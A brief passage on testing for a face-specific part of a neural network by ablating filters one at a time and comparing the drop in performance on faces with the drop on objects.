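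The average drops of two chosen sets cannot show whether the network also has a distinct part for faces. One way to find out is to remove each filter in a layer separately and plot the drop on faces against the drop on objects. Two clusters with few filters between them would support separate parts, provided that neither task relies on filters with many spare copies. A continuous spread would mean that some filters are more specialised for faces than others, but that the experimenter chooses where the face part ends.
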